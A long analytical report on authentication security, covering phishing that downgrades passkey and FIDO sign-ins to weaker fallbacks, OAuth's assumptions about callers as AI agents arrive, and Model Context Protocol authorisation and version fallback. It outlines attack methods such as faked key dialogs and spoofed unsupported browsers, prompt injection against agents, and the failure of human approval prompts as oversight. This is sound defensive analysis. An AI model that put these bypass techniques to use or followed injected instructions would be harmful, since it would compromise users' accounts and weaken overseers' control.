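People lose devices and break security keys, so websites keep other ways to sign in. *Is Real-time Phishing Eliminated with FIDO?* (Ulqinaku, Assal and colleagues, 2021) examined 100 of the most popular websites and found that 23 supported FIDO. All 23 let users choose a weaker second factor instead, and most made users set up a weaker method before they could register a security key.

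The researchers then built an imitation of Google's login page and tested it on 51 people. The page asked for the security key, ignored the response, and then asked for a one-time code as if it were an extra precaution. In a real attack, the attacker would pass that code to the genuine site, which would accept it in place of the key. Of the participants, 55% fell for this, and the researchers judged that another 35% might do so in practice. The remaining 10% became suspicious of the email or the web address before they reached the security key step, so the study doesn't show whether they would have noticed the switch to a weaker method.

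Ulqinaku and colleagues took advantage of a compatibility feature. Under the newer version of FIDO, the browser shows a box with the site's real address whenever a page tries to use the key. Browsers also supported older functions that did not trigger this box, and the researchers used one of those and showed a picture of the box instead. They stress that they did not break FIDO's cryptography or exploit a flaw in the standard.

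The one exception they knew of was Google's Advanced Protection, an opt-in programme that accepts only security keys at login. Its drawback is that when users lose their keys, staff have to recover the accounts by other means, which is expensive and hard to extend to millions of people.

Sign-in methods weaker than passkeys are still common. In *State of Passkey Authentication in the Wild*, Bhardwaj and Sastry (2026) tried to scan the 100,000 most popular websites. They could not reach about a fifth of them, and detected passkey support on 9,397. Many of these sites supported passkeys only indirectly, through buttons such as "Sign in with Google". Major services that had adopted passkeys mostly offered them alongside passwords and older second factors.

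Some fallbacks exist for old or unusual software. Entra ID, for example, does not support passkeys in every browser. Proofpoint's *Don't Phish-let Me Down* showed in 2025 that a phishing site could pose as an unsupported browser, which led Entra ID to offer the victim a different sign-in method. The attack worked only if the account had another method, but Proofpoint noted that most do, because administrators want a way to recover accounts. Proofpoint had not seen criminals use the attack at the time, and suggested that accounts without passkeys were easier targets.

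Push Security's *Authorization phishing* has since reported real attacks that get around passkeys. Some steer victims to a weaker second factor. Others target app-specific passwords, which exist for programs that can't handle a second factor, or the codes people use to sign in on devices such as televisions. Push Security sells protection against these attacks and does not say in its summary how common they are.

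Security companies disagree about how much security a passkey adds while a password still works. Netcraft's *Phishing After Passkeys* argues that an optional passkey effectively adds none, because an attacker can bypass it. Proofpoint still recommends passkeys, and found that ordinary phishing kits stop with an error when they encounter one. Netcraft is right about attackers who prepare to exploit the password fallback, but its conclusion is too strong for the many who use standard tools, at least until the toolmakers adapt.

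In their review *An Analysis of Attack Vectors Against FIDO2 Authentication*, Berladskyy and Aßmuth (2026) rated attacks by difficulty. Attacks on passkeys themselves required malware on the victim's device or an attacker nearby, but the researchers rated it easy to tell a victim that passkeys are temporarily unavailable and ask for the password. These ratings are judgements, not measurements, but they agree with what Ulqinaku and colleagues found in practice.

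### What happens when a route closes

In these cases the newer control generally worked for callers who used it, and the weakness was in another route. Sometimes, though, the newer control itself was flawed. *Pass the Passkey* (Olshtein, 2026), a study from the security company Palo Alto Networks, found services that accepted a passkey without checking that the device had verified its user, for example by fingerprint or PIN. Skipping that check reduces two factors to one, and closing every password route would not fix it.

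The cases support the rule that a system is only as secure as the weakest route it accepts, but routes differ in what they give access to and what a caller needs to use them. An attacker using password-only SMTP needs a stolen password and can only send mail. The flaw in Azure AD Graph gave access to the whole directory and required no password or token from the victim. The PKCE attack works only against clients that do not use the "state" value or do not check it properly. Similarly, an old key in an agent's settings could be a minor or a serious weakness, depending on what it opens and who can obtain it.

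The best test of the rule would compare break-ins before and after an operator closed a route. Microsoft's shutdown of basic authentication for email was large enough for such a comparison, but Microsoft's notice doesn't include one. Even if most password attacks had used basic authentication, closing it might not have prevented most break-ins, because attackers can switch to other methods. For example, Proofpoint describes phishing kits that capture a one-time code as the victim enters it, so a second factor makes a stolen password harder to use but not useless.

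Proofpoint's own experiment comes closer to a controlled comparison. A standard phishing kit failed against an account with a passkey. A modified kit succeeded, but only if the account also had a weaker sign-in method. For this technique on this service, the attack therefore depended on the weaker method, but the experiment cannot show how many break-ins an organisation would prevent by disabling it.

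Closing a route also does not undo what someone has already done through it. Berladskyy and Aßmuth point out that an attacker who steals a password can sign in and register their own passkey, which keeps working after the victim changes the password. *New Phishing Toolkit Uses Passkeys to Maintain Access After Password Resets* (Townsend, August 2026) reports on a criminal toolkit that can do this. Okta's *Vishing actors target Entra passkey enrollment* describes a separate campaign in which callers appear to have talked people into approving a passkey that the attacker was registering. An organisation that turns off passwords therefore also has to review the passkeys registered while passwords still worked.

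## The theoretical argument: what identity systems assume about a caller

An organisation could close every old route and still have trouble with agents, because the newer sign-in methods also rest on assumptions about who or what is calling. Of the seven assumptions that matter here, some are part of OAuth's design and others come from how services use it. Existing OAuth extensions fix several of them, but in most cases only partly.

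### A person reads and understands the consent screen

OAuth relies on the user to read, understand and judge a request once, at the consent screen. This is manageable for someone who connects one calendar application. South expects that a single user could have dozens of agents making thousands of decisions a day, and that people facing a stream of requests will start to approve them by reflex. In one of South's examples, a marketing analyst tells an agent to move an advertising budget towards whatever gets the most clicks. Within seconds, the agent makes hundreds of calls to pause campaigns, change bids and transfer money, and nobody could review them one at a time.

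Related evidence comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which can ask the user for approval before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of these prompts. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. But the blog Hyrax, which attributes its figures to Anthropic's tests, reports that people caught only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands. The share they blocked fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic used its comparison of manual approval with an automated check to justify switching to the check. Claude Code's prompts concern single commands, not OAuth permissions, but both depend on a person's attention.

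One repair is the detailed authorisation request, an OAuth extension defined in RFC 9396. It lets an application describe the access it wants in structured terms, such as a payment of a stated amount to a stated payee. The user then has something specific to approve, but may still face too many requests. South suggests that people approve limits in advance, such as a budget, and that software enforce them and refer only unusual actions to a person. South concedes that this conflicts with giving an agent the least access it needs, because nobody knows beforehand exactly what a flexible agent will do.

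### A registered program behaves in a fixed way

Whoever approves an application at registration expects it to keep doing the same kind of thing. *Agent IAM Is Not Service IAM* (tianpan.co, 2026) gives the example of a backup tool with permission to read files. The developer who arranged that access knows what the tool will do with it, but an agent with the same permission decides at runtime what to read and why. Kalyanasundaram points out in *Identity and Access Management for AI Agents* that the same identity may therefore attempt very different actions from one run to the next.

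The identifier from registration is also too coarse. CrowdStrike's *The Identity Problem Hiding in AI Agent Deployments* explains that the client identifier in an OAuth token refers to a registered application, and that OAuth has no standard way to identify a single session of that application. Many people may use the same coding agent at once for unrelated work, and each session may need different permissions.

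Short-lived credentials help with part of this. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a draft submitted to the IETF, proposes that every agent have a unique identifier and credentials that expire soon. Before issuing or renewing a credential, the identity system can check the agent's software and the environment it runs in, so an organisation can stop renewing credentials for an agent that someone has modified. These checks can establish which program is running, but not what its language model will do.

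### An action under a user's token expresses the user's will

A service that receives a valid user token normally treats the call as something the user wants. But an agent may have had to infer the task from something like a forwarded email, and South adds that it must also infer how much authority the user meant to give it. The agent can get this wrong even without an attacker.

An AI agent can also follow somebody else's instructions. In prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions into text that the model will read, such as a web page or a job application. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that language models do not inherently distinguish instructions from data. Developers are trying to add this distinction through training and detection.

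The closest existing fix is token exchange that names the actor. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, 2020) distinguishes two ways a program can act for a user. In impersonation, the program receives the user's rights within some limits, and the service cannot tell it from the user. In delegation, the token also identifies the program, in a field called "act", for actor. This corrects the record of who acted but does not show whether the user wanted the action.

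### Scopes capture the purpose of access

Services use scopes as a stand-in for the purpose the user agreed to. CrowdStrike describes an agent that handles personnel cases and has general access to salary data. The agent should see only the salary of the employee whose case it is working on, but its scope stays the same from case to case. Alex Simons of Microsoft has called for scopes that cover narrower sets of data, such as last week's photos, the files in one folder or a single customer's record.

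A token that works at several services can make the problem worse. Under Jones's standard, a client that requests *s* scopes at *t* services asks for every combination, or *s* × *t* permissions. An agent that needs to read a calendar and send mail might request "read" and "send" at both services. It needs two permissions but has asked for four, including permission to read all the mail. The agent can avoid this by requesting a separate token for each service, with only the scope needed there.

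Detailed authorisation requests can narrow access further. Simons considers them a start but wants something that scales better for agents. McGuinness, in *Mission Bound OAuth Profile*, also points out that such a request describes the authority but not the task it serves. McGuinness (2026), in *Mission-Bound Authorization for OAuth 2.0*, therefore proposes that the sign-in service keep a record of the task the user approved and tie each token to it. Ending the task would also stop the agent from renewing its tokens.

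Someone still has to turn the user's request into the right permissions. Kasselman and colleagues expect this to happen before the agent asks for access, but treat the method as out of scope for their draft. Hingnikar and Aguiar, two Okta employees, say in their 2026 presentation *From Scopes To Intent* that inferring intent is not a solved problem.

### Confirmation dialogs in the interface suffice

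A website may show an "Are you sure?" prompt before it deletes something, yet carry out the same deletion immediately when a program requests it. This made sense if the only direct callers were carefully written programs, whose developers had already decided when a deletion was appropriate. An agent may itself decide to delete something in a situation that no developer considered, as in the Railway case in the section on incident reports.

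The agent's own application can show a dialog instead, but the service cannot tell whether the user answered it. Kasselman and colleagues therefore insist that a click in the agent's interface is not authorisation until the sign-in service has turned it into a verifiable permission. A standard called CIBA supports this by letting an application ask the sign-in service to contact the user, for instance through a phone notification. But the application has to start that process, which works poorly when the need for approval emerges halfway through a task.

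Lombardo's *Assembly Required* describes a newer draft in which the service itself requires approval for sensitive operations. When an agent requests one, the service responds with a signed challenge. The sign-in service then obtains approval and issues a token for that transaction alone. An agent could not skip this check by calling the service directly. This would be a nearly complete fix for operations that the service marks as sensitive, though it again depends on a person reading the request.

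### Human pace limits damage before access is revoked

McGuinness argues in *Identity as Infrastructure* that companies designed their identity systems for work at human speed. If a caller performs *r* actions a second and it takes *t* seconds to cut off access, up to *r* × *t* actions get through. If the organisation takes ten minutes to notice a problem, a person who acts once every ten seconds completes 60 actions in that time, while an agent that makes ten calls a second completes 6,000.

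Short-lived credentials reduce *t*. If the agent's token lasts one minute and the sign-in service refuses to renew it, the maximum falls to 600. South also proposes credentials that work for only a fixed number of operations, however fast the agent performs them. Neither limit helps much if the first call does the damage.

Revocation can also be incomplete. Jones explains that exchanging one token for another creates no lasting link between them, so revoking the first does not necessarily revoke the second. South points to the Shared Signals Framework, an OpenID standard that lets systems notify each other almost immediately when access has ended. It works only if every system involved receives those messages and acts on them.

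Some agents keep working long after the user's session has expired. South describes one that spends several weeks setting up equipment, accounts and benefits for a new employee. South recommends giving such an agent a lasting identity of its own, but warns that this identity would be valuable to a thief.

### Delegation goes one step

Basic OAuth covers one user who authorises one application to use a service. Agents may pass parts of a task to other agents, and South argues that each should receive less authority than the one before. Token exchange makes this possible by letting an agent trade the token it received for a narrower one that works at the next service. The new token can also list the earlier agents in the chain.

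OAuth has had a concept of delegation chains, though an incomplete one, since Jones's standard of 2020. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Authorising Autonomous Agents at Scale* therefore overstates the problem when it claims that OAuth has none. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, note that the standard sets no common rules for preserving or checking the chain over repeated exchanges. Kalyanasundaram adds that token exchange narrows authority one step at a time, and that working out the total authority of a long or improvised chain remains unsolved.

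### One email, two agents

Suppose Ana asks a planning agent to tell Tuesday's attendees that their meeting has moved to Thursday. The planning agent gives the job to a mail agent, which calls Ana's mail service. Ana has approved the scope "send mail".

In the simplest arrangement, the planning agent gives its access token to the mail agent, which presents it to the mail service. The token identifies Ana as the user and the planning agent as the client, so the service has no sign that a second agent is involved. Kasselman and colleagues warn against a similar practice, in which a tool forwards a token it received from an agent, because this makes tokens easier to steal and misuse.

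With token exchange, the planning agent's token works only at the mail agent. The mail agent sends that token to the sign-in service, along with one that proves its own identity, and asks for a new token to use at the mail service. If policy allows the mail agent to act for Ana, the sign-in service issues a token that names both Ana and the mail agent.

| What the mail service can see | Ana's token passed along | Token from an exchange |
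|---|---|---|
| User | Ana | Ana |
| Agent making the call | Appears to be the planning agent | Mail agent |
| Earlier agent | No separate record | Planning agent, if the sign-in service recorded it |
| Permitted action | Send mail | Send mail |
| Where the token works | Mail service and anywhere else that accepts it | Mail service only |
| What Ana asked for | Not shown | Not shown |

The exchanged token gives a better record and limits where a thief could use it. The service may use the identities of Ana and the mail agent to decide whether to allow the call, but Jones's standard forbids it from considering the planning agent, which the token lists only for information.

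Suppose the mail agent misreads an old email thread and sends the attendees a confidential contract as well as the new meeting time. Both messages arrive with the same valid token, from the same agent acting for the same user, and the scope covers both. The service bases its decision on the token and the call, which could have been identical if Ana had asked the agent to send the contract, so it can't distinguish the mistake from a real request. More accurate names in the token don't change this, because the service can't check what Ana asked for.

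A detailed authorisation request could restrict the mail agent to the attendees' addresses, but the agent would still send them the contract. Adding a record of Ana's request to the token would let the service compare the request with the message, but the service would then have to judge whether the two match. McGuinness accepts in *Open World OAuth Still Needs Mission Shaping* that OAuth can't make that judgement by itself.

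The comparison is easier when the user's conditions are precise. South describes Google's Agent Payments Protocol, in which a user signs an instruction to buy something and an agent may complete the purchase alone only if the purchase meets the stated conditions exactly. A program can check a price limit, but it is much harder to write a rule for which attachments belong in an email about a meeting.

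### The confused deputy

A related failure, known as the confused deputy, was identified long before language models. Hardy (1988), in *The Confused Deputy*, describes a case at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into executable form, and name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also collected usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so Tymshare's staff gave it permission to write anywhere in that directory. The company's billing file was stored there too.

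A customer named the billing file as the destination for the compiler's debugging output. The operating system checked whether the compiler was allowed to write there. It was, so the compiler overwrote the billing records.

Hardy traces the failure to the compiler having authority from two sources. It should have used the customer's authority to write the debugging output and its own to write the statistics, but it had no way to specify to the operating system which one to use. The customer couldn't overwrite the billing file directly, but could induce the compiler, acting as a deputy, to overwrite it using the compiler's own authority.

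The compiler's code was correct when its developers wrote it, but it became unsafe when staff later gave the compiler permission to write in the directory. Similarly, a safe component can become unsafe without any change to its code when an organisation connects an agent to an old program or gives an existing account new permissions.

Tymshare added a way for a program to choose between its two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that identify a resource and carry permission to use it. The customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and could supply one for the billing file only if the customer already had access to it. Hardy warned that systems which added capabilities to their traditional permissions sometimes ended up with the disadvantages of both.

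The NCSC calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". According to the news site The Record, the traditional fixes do not apply to language models. Capabilities do not fully solve the problem for them because an injected instruction can lead an agent to use a legitimate capability for the wrong purpose, whereas a compiler uses each capability where its code specifies. Capabilities can still limit the harm. An agent with access to only one folder cannot open another, whatever it has read. South discusses two token formats based on this idea, Macaroons and Biscuits, which let an agent create a more restricted token for a helper without contacting the sign-in service.

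### What the OpenID Foundation found

South's 2025 paper for the OpenID Foundation is the fullest attempt to identify where current standards are sufficient. These standards work well for simple agents, such as a company assistant that looks up a customer, updates a project plan and searches internal documents while an employee is present. The employee, the agent and the tools use the same sign-in service, where administrators can set the rules for all of them.

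South describes problems with work that crosses organisations or outlasts the user's session, and with agents that serve several people at once. If a finance director's agent answers questions in a group chat, it may reveal salaries that only the director is allowed to see. The agent should use only the permissions that everyone in the chat shares, but an OAuth token represents one user's authority, and South found no standard way to calculate the overlap.

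These conclusions come from analysing standards and scenarios, not from measuring deployed systems. The OpenID Foundation's announcement of the paper, *New whitepaper tackles AI agent identity challenges* (2025), adds that current methods work well only because agents are still fairly simple and need frequent human oversight. That is less true of agents now. When Anthropic made automatic approval the default on several Claude Code plans in August 2026, it described agents that users could leave running for hours.

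South also offers a way to keep older services in use. A gateway can check an agent's detailed token and then swap it for the simple API key that an old service expects. The organisation gets newer controls, but the old service still receives only the key, so only the gateway has a record of the user and the agent. The gateway's rules also apply only if callers cannot use the key to reach the service directly.

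### The case that the fault is neglected practice

Most of these assumptions were unreliable before agents arrived. Scripts have always called services directly, without a confirmation dialog and far faster than a person. People also misjudged sign-in pages in the phishing experiment by Ulqinaku and colleagues, which involved no agents. Jones's 2020 standard uses a chain of ordinary services as its example.

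Ordinary service accounts are also poorly managed. Kalyanasundaram notes that they often have no owner or expiry date, and cites industry reports that programs and their credentials outnumber human identities in companies by about 144 to 1 and that the great majority have more access than they need. An organisation that connects an agent through such an account has a serious problem, but much of that problem existed before the agent was connected.

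Lombardo, an identity specialist at Amazon's cloud business and a co-author of the Kasselman draft, concludes that the industry has the standards it needs but hasn't yet put them together, which Lombardo calls an "assembly gap". On this view, an agent is a workload, a running program that needs an identity like any other, and the industry already has ways to identify workloads, give them short-lived credentials and record whom they act for. Lombardo notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Snowflake now let customers' programs sign in without static keys. Kasselman and colleagues warn that inventing separate systems for agents would duplicate this work and produce incompatible products. By September 2026 an IETF working group on workload identity had adopted their draft, and NIST, the American standards agency, has also argued for building on established identity standards (see the section on adoption).

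This case is strong where the failure involves static keys, missing owners or excessive permissions, because organisations can correct all of these without deciding whether agents are a new kind of caller. It is weaker where the failure concerns the purpose of a request. An organisation that followed all this advice still could not tell from Ana's token whether the contract should have been sent. Lombardo accepts that an agent chooses its tools through reasoning that happens after it is deployed, and lists mid-task approval as a real gap. Some of the parts that organisations would need to assemble are also unfinished drafts.

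### Whether agents need their own kind of identity

Simons wants sign-in services to register agents separately from OAuth clients and give them their own permissions. A service could then tell that its caller was an agent and whether the agent was acting for a user, for itself or for another agent. Kasselman and colleagues instead treat agents as OAuth clients, using the token's client field to identify the agent and its subject field to identify the user.

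CrowdStrike objects that these two fields leave out the particular session and the relationship between the user and the agent. A programmer who starts a coding agent has delegated some authority to it, but an employee whose personnel case an agent picks up may have delegated none. Jones's actor field can show that delegation has occurred, but not these finer differences.

The positions are closer than they sound, and either could produce a token that marks its holder as an agent. Kalyanasundaram wants agents to have full identities with accountable owners, but would build them from OAuth and other existing standards. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, would keep the actor field and standardize its use, including a label for the type of actor.

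How a service would use that label matters more than whether the agent is formally a client. The service could require approval for deletions, allow fewer calls or keep a separate log. A service that treats all callers alike would gain little beyond a clearer record. A separate identity also lets an organisation give an agent less access than its user has. This is a substantial benefit, but a workload identity with its own permissions also provides it.

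### Which assumptions are new problems

Sorting the assumptions requires judgement, because none of these works compares failure rates before and after agents.

| Assumption | When it fails | Most useful existing repair | Extent of repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human pace limits damage | Before agents | Short-lived credentials and limits on the number of operations | Partial |
| Delegation goes one step | Before agents | Token exchange with named actors | Partial: rules for long chains are incomplete |
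| People understand the consent screen | Before agents, and agents make it worse | Detailed authorisation requests | Partial: people may still approve by reflex |
| A user's token expresses the user's will | Before agents, and agents make it worse | Token exchange with a named actor | Partial: repairs the record of who acted |
| Scopes capture purpose | Before agents, and agents make it worse | Detailed authorisation requests and tokens bound to one server | Partial: limits access but does not establish purpose |
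| Dialogs in the interface suffice | Before agents, and agents make it worse | Approval that the service itself enforces | Nearly complete for chosen operations, once the draft is in use |
| A registered program behaves in a fixed way | Mainly with agents | Short-lived credentials with checks on the software | Partial: does not constrain the model's choices |

Agents break the assumptions in the first two rows when they improvise a chain of helpers or work quickly for hours. A chain of ordinary services or a fast script breaks the same assumptions, and the same fixes apply.

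Only the last assumption fails almost exclusively for agents. Conventional programs also change when their makers update them, and some behave differently depending on their input, but a developer decides in advance which actions they can take and under what conditions. An organisation can approve an agent's software, check that nobody has altered it and still not know what the agent will do with its access on the next task.

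## What the Model Context Protocol's specifications keep for older software

MCP has had five versions in less than two years, the first in November 2024 and the latest in July 2026. With each new version, its maintainers had to decide what would happen to software written for earlier ones. The specifications record these decisions as things software must, should or may do.

### Authorisation in five versions

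The first version of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) had no authorisation framework. The second version added one in March 2025, according to *Key Changes* (Model Context Protocol, 2025), a list of differences between the two. MCP's original purpose was to connect a single application to a server process on the same computer, as Jaiswal (2026) explains in *MCP 2026-07-28*, a guide for the Agentic AI Foundation, which now oversees the protocol.

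The first Model Context Protocol (2025) authorisation rules, from March of that year, adopted OAuth 2.1 and required PKCE, the protection based on a one-time secret. They also allowed for simpler servers that had no metadata, a file listing a service's addresses and supported features. A client normally uses this file to learn where to send the user. If a server had no such file, the client had to try a set of default addresses on the same site.

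That fallback lasted three months. According to Descope, a company that sells sign-in software, the June 2025 version removed the default addresses and made metadata compulsory. That version also moved token issuing from MCP servers to a separate sign-in service. Parecki (2025), an editor of the OAuth 2.1 draft, described the aim as making MCP "more compatible with existing OAuth systems". The maintainers thus gave up compatibility with some early MCP servers while bringing the protocol closer to older identity systems.

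In November 2025, the Model Context Protocol (2025) specification introduced a new preferred way to register clients. It also requires a client to stop if the sign-in service's metadata does not show support for PKCE. A service that lacks PKCE or does not advertise it therefore cannot serve conforming MCP clients, even if other applications still use the service.

The July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol added a check on which sign-in service sent a reply, deprecated the older automatic registration method and changed how programs agree on a version. The changes listed since then update a reference to one registration standard but do not alter the fallback rules or restore the deprecated method.

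Authorisation has been optional in every version since March 2025, so a remote server that accepts requests from anyone can still conform to the latest version. The stricter requirements apply only to software that uses authorisation.

### Registering with unfamiliar services

In the calendar example, a developer registers the assistant by hand with one calendar company, but an MCP client may have to work with any server a user chooses, including servers that did not exist when the client was written. The March 2025 rules give this as a reason for automatic registration, along with the burden that manual registration would place on users. If 50 applications each had to work with 1,000 sign-in services, they would need 50,000 registrations in total.

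Dynamic client registration automates this work. The client sends its details to the sign-in service, which returns an identifier and sometimes a secret. Nobody fills in a form, but every service must accept registrations from unknown programs. Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond (2026), in *From TCP/IP to MCP*, explain that dynamic registration put too much responsibility on MCP server developers, who often lacked the expertise to implement it correctly. Zhou and colleagues found registration flaws in nearly all the servers they tested, as the next section describes.

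In the newer method, the application's developer publishes one file, called a client metadata document, at a web address that becomes the client's identifier. The file contains the application's name and the addresses to which a sign-in service may return the user. When the client requests access, the service fetches the file and checks that the identifier inside it exactly matches the web address and that the return address in the request appears in the file. The 50 applications in the example would need 50 files instead of 50,000 registrations.

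Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* adds that these identifiers keep working when an MCP server moves to a different sign-in service, while a client that used dynamic registration has to register again. The newer method also carries a risk, because the sign-in service fetches an address supplied by an unknown program. According to the November 2025 rules, a malicious client could use this to make the service send requests to private addresses.

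Dynamic registration lost its status gradually. The Model Context Protocol rules of June 2025 still recommended it. The November version made it optional and recommended metadata documents instead, and the July 2026 version deprecated it. New software should not adopt it, but it remains available for sign-in services that do not support metadata documents. A client that supports every method should try them in this order:

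1. Use registration details that it already holds for the service.
2. Use a metadata document, if the service advertises support for this method.
3. Use dynamic registration, if the service supports it.
4. Ask the user to enter the details.

This order is a recommendation for clients and does not require a sign-in service that supports both automatic methods to switch off the older one, dynamic registration. A program could then choose the older method, but this would be a legacy route only if it let the program avoid a protection that the newer method provides. Whether it does depends partly on the service, since the March 2025 rules let operators set their own policies for dynamic registration.

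### At least a year's notice

Before 2026, MCP had no formal process for removing features, and Jaiswal notes that breaking changes could come without warning. The July 2026 version came with a policy that keeps a deprecated feature in the specification for at least twelve months. Model Context Protocol's *Deprecated Features* lists dynamic registration as eligible for removal in the first version released on or after 28 July 2027. The core maintainers will decide whether to remove it then or later.

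The policy treats HTTP+SSE, an early way of carrying messages to remote servers, differently from other older features. Its notice period is three months from the policy's final approval, because it has been deprecated since March 2025 and developers had already been warned. The register does not yet list any feature as removed.

The Model Context Protocol's official Python development kit also still implements everything the July version deprecated, but it now displays warnings, according to the kit's guide *Deprecated features*.

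The notice period gives developers time to migrate, but it also keeps dynamic registration, which has known problems, available for at least a year. Removing it from the specification will not switch it off in existing systems. Microsoft could shut off basic authentication because it ran the email service, but MCP's maintainers do not run the thousands of clients and sign-in services that other organisations have deployed. Dynamic registration could remain in use for years after its deprecation, as export-grade encryption did on web servers, unless operators or the makers of popular clients drop it.

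### Modern, legacy and dual-era software

Until July 2026, an MCP client and server began with a handshake in which they agreed on a protocol version and opened a session. Under the July version, each request includes its protocol version and the information the server needs to handle it. Jaiswal attributes this change to the difficulty of running MCP on a large scale. Sessions tied a client to one machine, so operators could not easily spread requests across several.

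Under the Model Context Protocol's compatibility rules, software is "modern" if it uses the new style of request, "legacy" if it uses the opening handshake, and "dual-era" if it supports both. These labels describe how two programs communicate and do not by themselves indicate how strictly either one checks authorisation.

| Client | Server | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Modern | Modern | Works |
| Modern | Legacy | Fails |
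| Legacy | Modern | Fails |
| Dual-era | Modern | Works in the modern style |
| Dual-era | Legacy | Works after the client falls back |
| Legacy | Dual-era | Works in the legacy style |

A modern server that does not support the requested version must return an error listing the versions it does support. The client can then choose one of them and retry. A dual-era client has a harder task with a legacy server, which may not recognise the request.

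On a local connection, the client first asks the server which versions it supports. If the client receives no answer, or an error that modern software would not produce, it falls back to the old handshake. The client treats silence as a sign of an old server because some legacy servers ignore any message that arrives before the handshake.

On a remote connection, the client sends a modern request and falls back if the server answers "bad request" without including a recognised modern error. A table in Model Context Protocol's *Versioning and Compatibility* gives a broader condition, allowing fallback after any error in a range that also includes "sign-in required" and "access forbidden", as long as the reply contains no recognised modern error. The difference matters because access controls produce the same kinds of reply when they refuse a request.

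Clients should remember which style a server uses, and may keep that information after a restart. They should test again if the remembered style stops working. But a dual-era server still accepts the old handshake, so a client that remembers the server as legacy may never get an error that prompts a new test.

### What the TypeScript kit does by default

Developers can use an official kit to handle these details. Model Context Protocol's *Protocol versions* documents the kit for TypeScript, a programming language common in web software. It gives clients three settings:

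- Legacy, the default, uses the 2025 handshake without checking whether the server supports anything newer.
- Automatic tests for the July 2026 version and falls back to the old handshake if the server does not support it.
- Pinned uses the July 2026 version only and refuses to connect if it is unavailable.

The kit's main component for remote servers supports both styles by default, although a developer can configure it to reject legacy clients. As a result, a client and a server that both support the July version will use an older one if the client's developer keeps the default setting. The documentation still listed these defaults in late November 2026, four months after the new version's release.

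This is not a forced downgrade, because nobody has interfered with the connection. The client's own settings call for the older version.

The documentation gives reasons to use the automatic setting cautiously. Some old local servers never answer the test message, so the client must wait for the attempt to time out. Others shut down when they receive it, so the kit tests a temporary copy of the server and then discards it. For command-line tools that start a server on every run, the documentation advises developers to keep the legacy default and offer the other settings as options.

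On the automatic setting, the kit is stricter about remote servers than the specification's broader wording. It does not treat "sign-in required" or "access forbidden" as a sign that a server is old, and it completes authorisation before determining the version. Model Context Protocol's *Supporting protocol revision 2026-07-28*, a migration guide for the kit, describes a gateway that forbids the modern test message but would let the old handshake through. The kit still does not fall back, because otherwise a refusal by an access control would cause the client to try the older version.

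The kit also does not fall back to the old handshake when a remote server fails to answer or reports an internal failure. Clients that run in a web browser are an exception, because browsers block some requests to other sites without giving the program a reason. If the browser blocks the test request, the kit tries the old handshake, since many 2025 servers do not include the new headers in their lists of permitted ones.

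### Whether falling back weakens authorisation

The July 2026 version introduced both the new style of request and stricter authorisation rules. In the TypeScript kit, a client that has enabled the stricter rules keeps them when it falls back to the older style. The kit's migration guide describes the new authorisation features as options that a developer enables separately from the protocol version. Once enabled, they apply to both modern and legacy connections. The kit's list of eleven differences between the two styles contains no authorisation check.

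To conform to the July rules, a developer still has to pass the kit the issuer value from the sign-in service's reply and store credentials with a record of which service issued them. The client must also remember what it learned about the sign-in service. If an MCP server asks for more permissions, the client must either start a new authorisation or handle the refusal itself. Developers can complete this work for a client on a legacy connection or leave it unfinished for one that uses the modern style, so the protocol version a client uses is a poor guide to which authorisation checks it performs.

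The specification allows more variation than the TypeScript kit does. Software written only to the November 2025 version does not have to follow rules added in July 2026. Another kit could also apply the new checks only when the new version is in use, so falling back to the older version would disable them. The TypeScript documentation shows that compatibility does not require this design, but it does not show what other products do.

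Some supervision tools may still depend on which version of the protocol a client uses. The Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* for July 2026 lists a requirement that remote clients put the requested operation and tool name in headers outside the main message. Jaiswal explains that gateways can use these headers to direct traffic without reading the message. Legacy requests do not have to include them, so an organisation that uses the headers to apply its own rules must handle legacy traffic another way or refuse it.

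### The issuer check

An agent may use several MCP servers whose sign-in services belong to different companies. In a mix-up attack, a client mistakes one sign-in service's reply for another's and sends the temporary code to the wrong service. Lauber (2026) proposed that sign-in services include their identifier, called the issuer value, in each reply and that clients check it.

The client first records the identifier of the intended service. When the reply arrives, the client must check that the issuer value matches this identifier character for character before it sends the code anywhere. A service that sends an issuer value must also announce this in its metadata, so the client can check whether to expect one.

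| Metadata announces the value | Reply contains the value | What the client must do |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Compare it with the record |
| Yes | No | Reject the reply |
| No | Yes | Compare it with the record |
| No | No | Proceed |

The rule in the last row keeps older sign-in services working. The Model Context Protocol authorisation rules recommend that services send the issuer value but do not yet require it, so a client cannot treat every missing value as suspicious. The maintainers expect to require it in a future version. Until then, clients have no issuer check for services that neither announce nor send the value.

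The rejection rule works much like the TLS 1.3 marker. Once a service has shown it supports the protection, a client can recognise its absence as a problem, while older services can continue as before. This depends on the client having genuine metadata. According to the rules, the check provides no protection if the client got the expected identifier from a source it did not validate.

The July version also requires clients to store registration credentials separately for each sign-in service and never to reuse one service's credentials with another. DROWN showed a similar danger in using one key on several servers.

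### The dispute over local servers

MCP's official kits start a local server by passing a command from the client's configuration to the operating system. OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains*, published in April 2026, argues that this is a critical flaw because the kits do not check the command. Anyone who can change the configuration can make the computer run any program. SecurityWeek reports that the command runs even if it fails to start a server.

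OX Security ran commands on six live platforms and listed ten registered vulnerabilities in products that use MCP. It estimated that up to 200,000 installations were vulnerable. The company sells protection against such vulnerabilities.

OX Security wanted Anthropic to change the official kits so that clients could start only servers listed in a manifest, or run only commands on an approved list. The bdtechtalks article *The 'by design' security flaw of Model Context Protocol (MCP)* describes the manifest as a fixed file of named servers that would replace free-form commands. Bucknall and colleagues point out that this change would have broken the way every existing local server starts. Server developers would have had to publish manifests, and client developers to enforce them.

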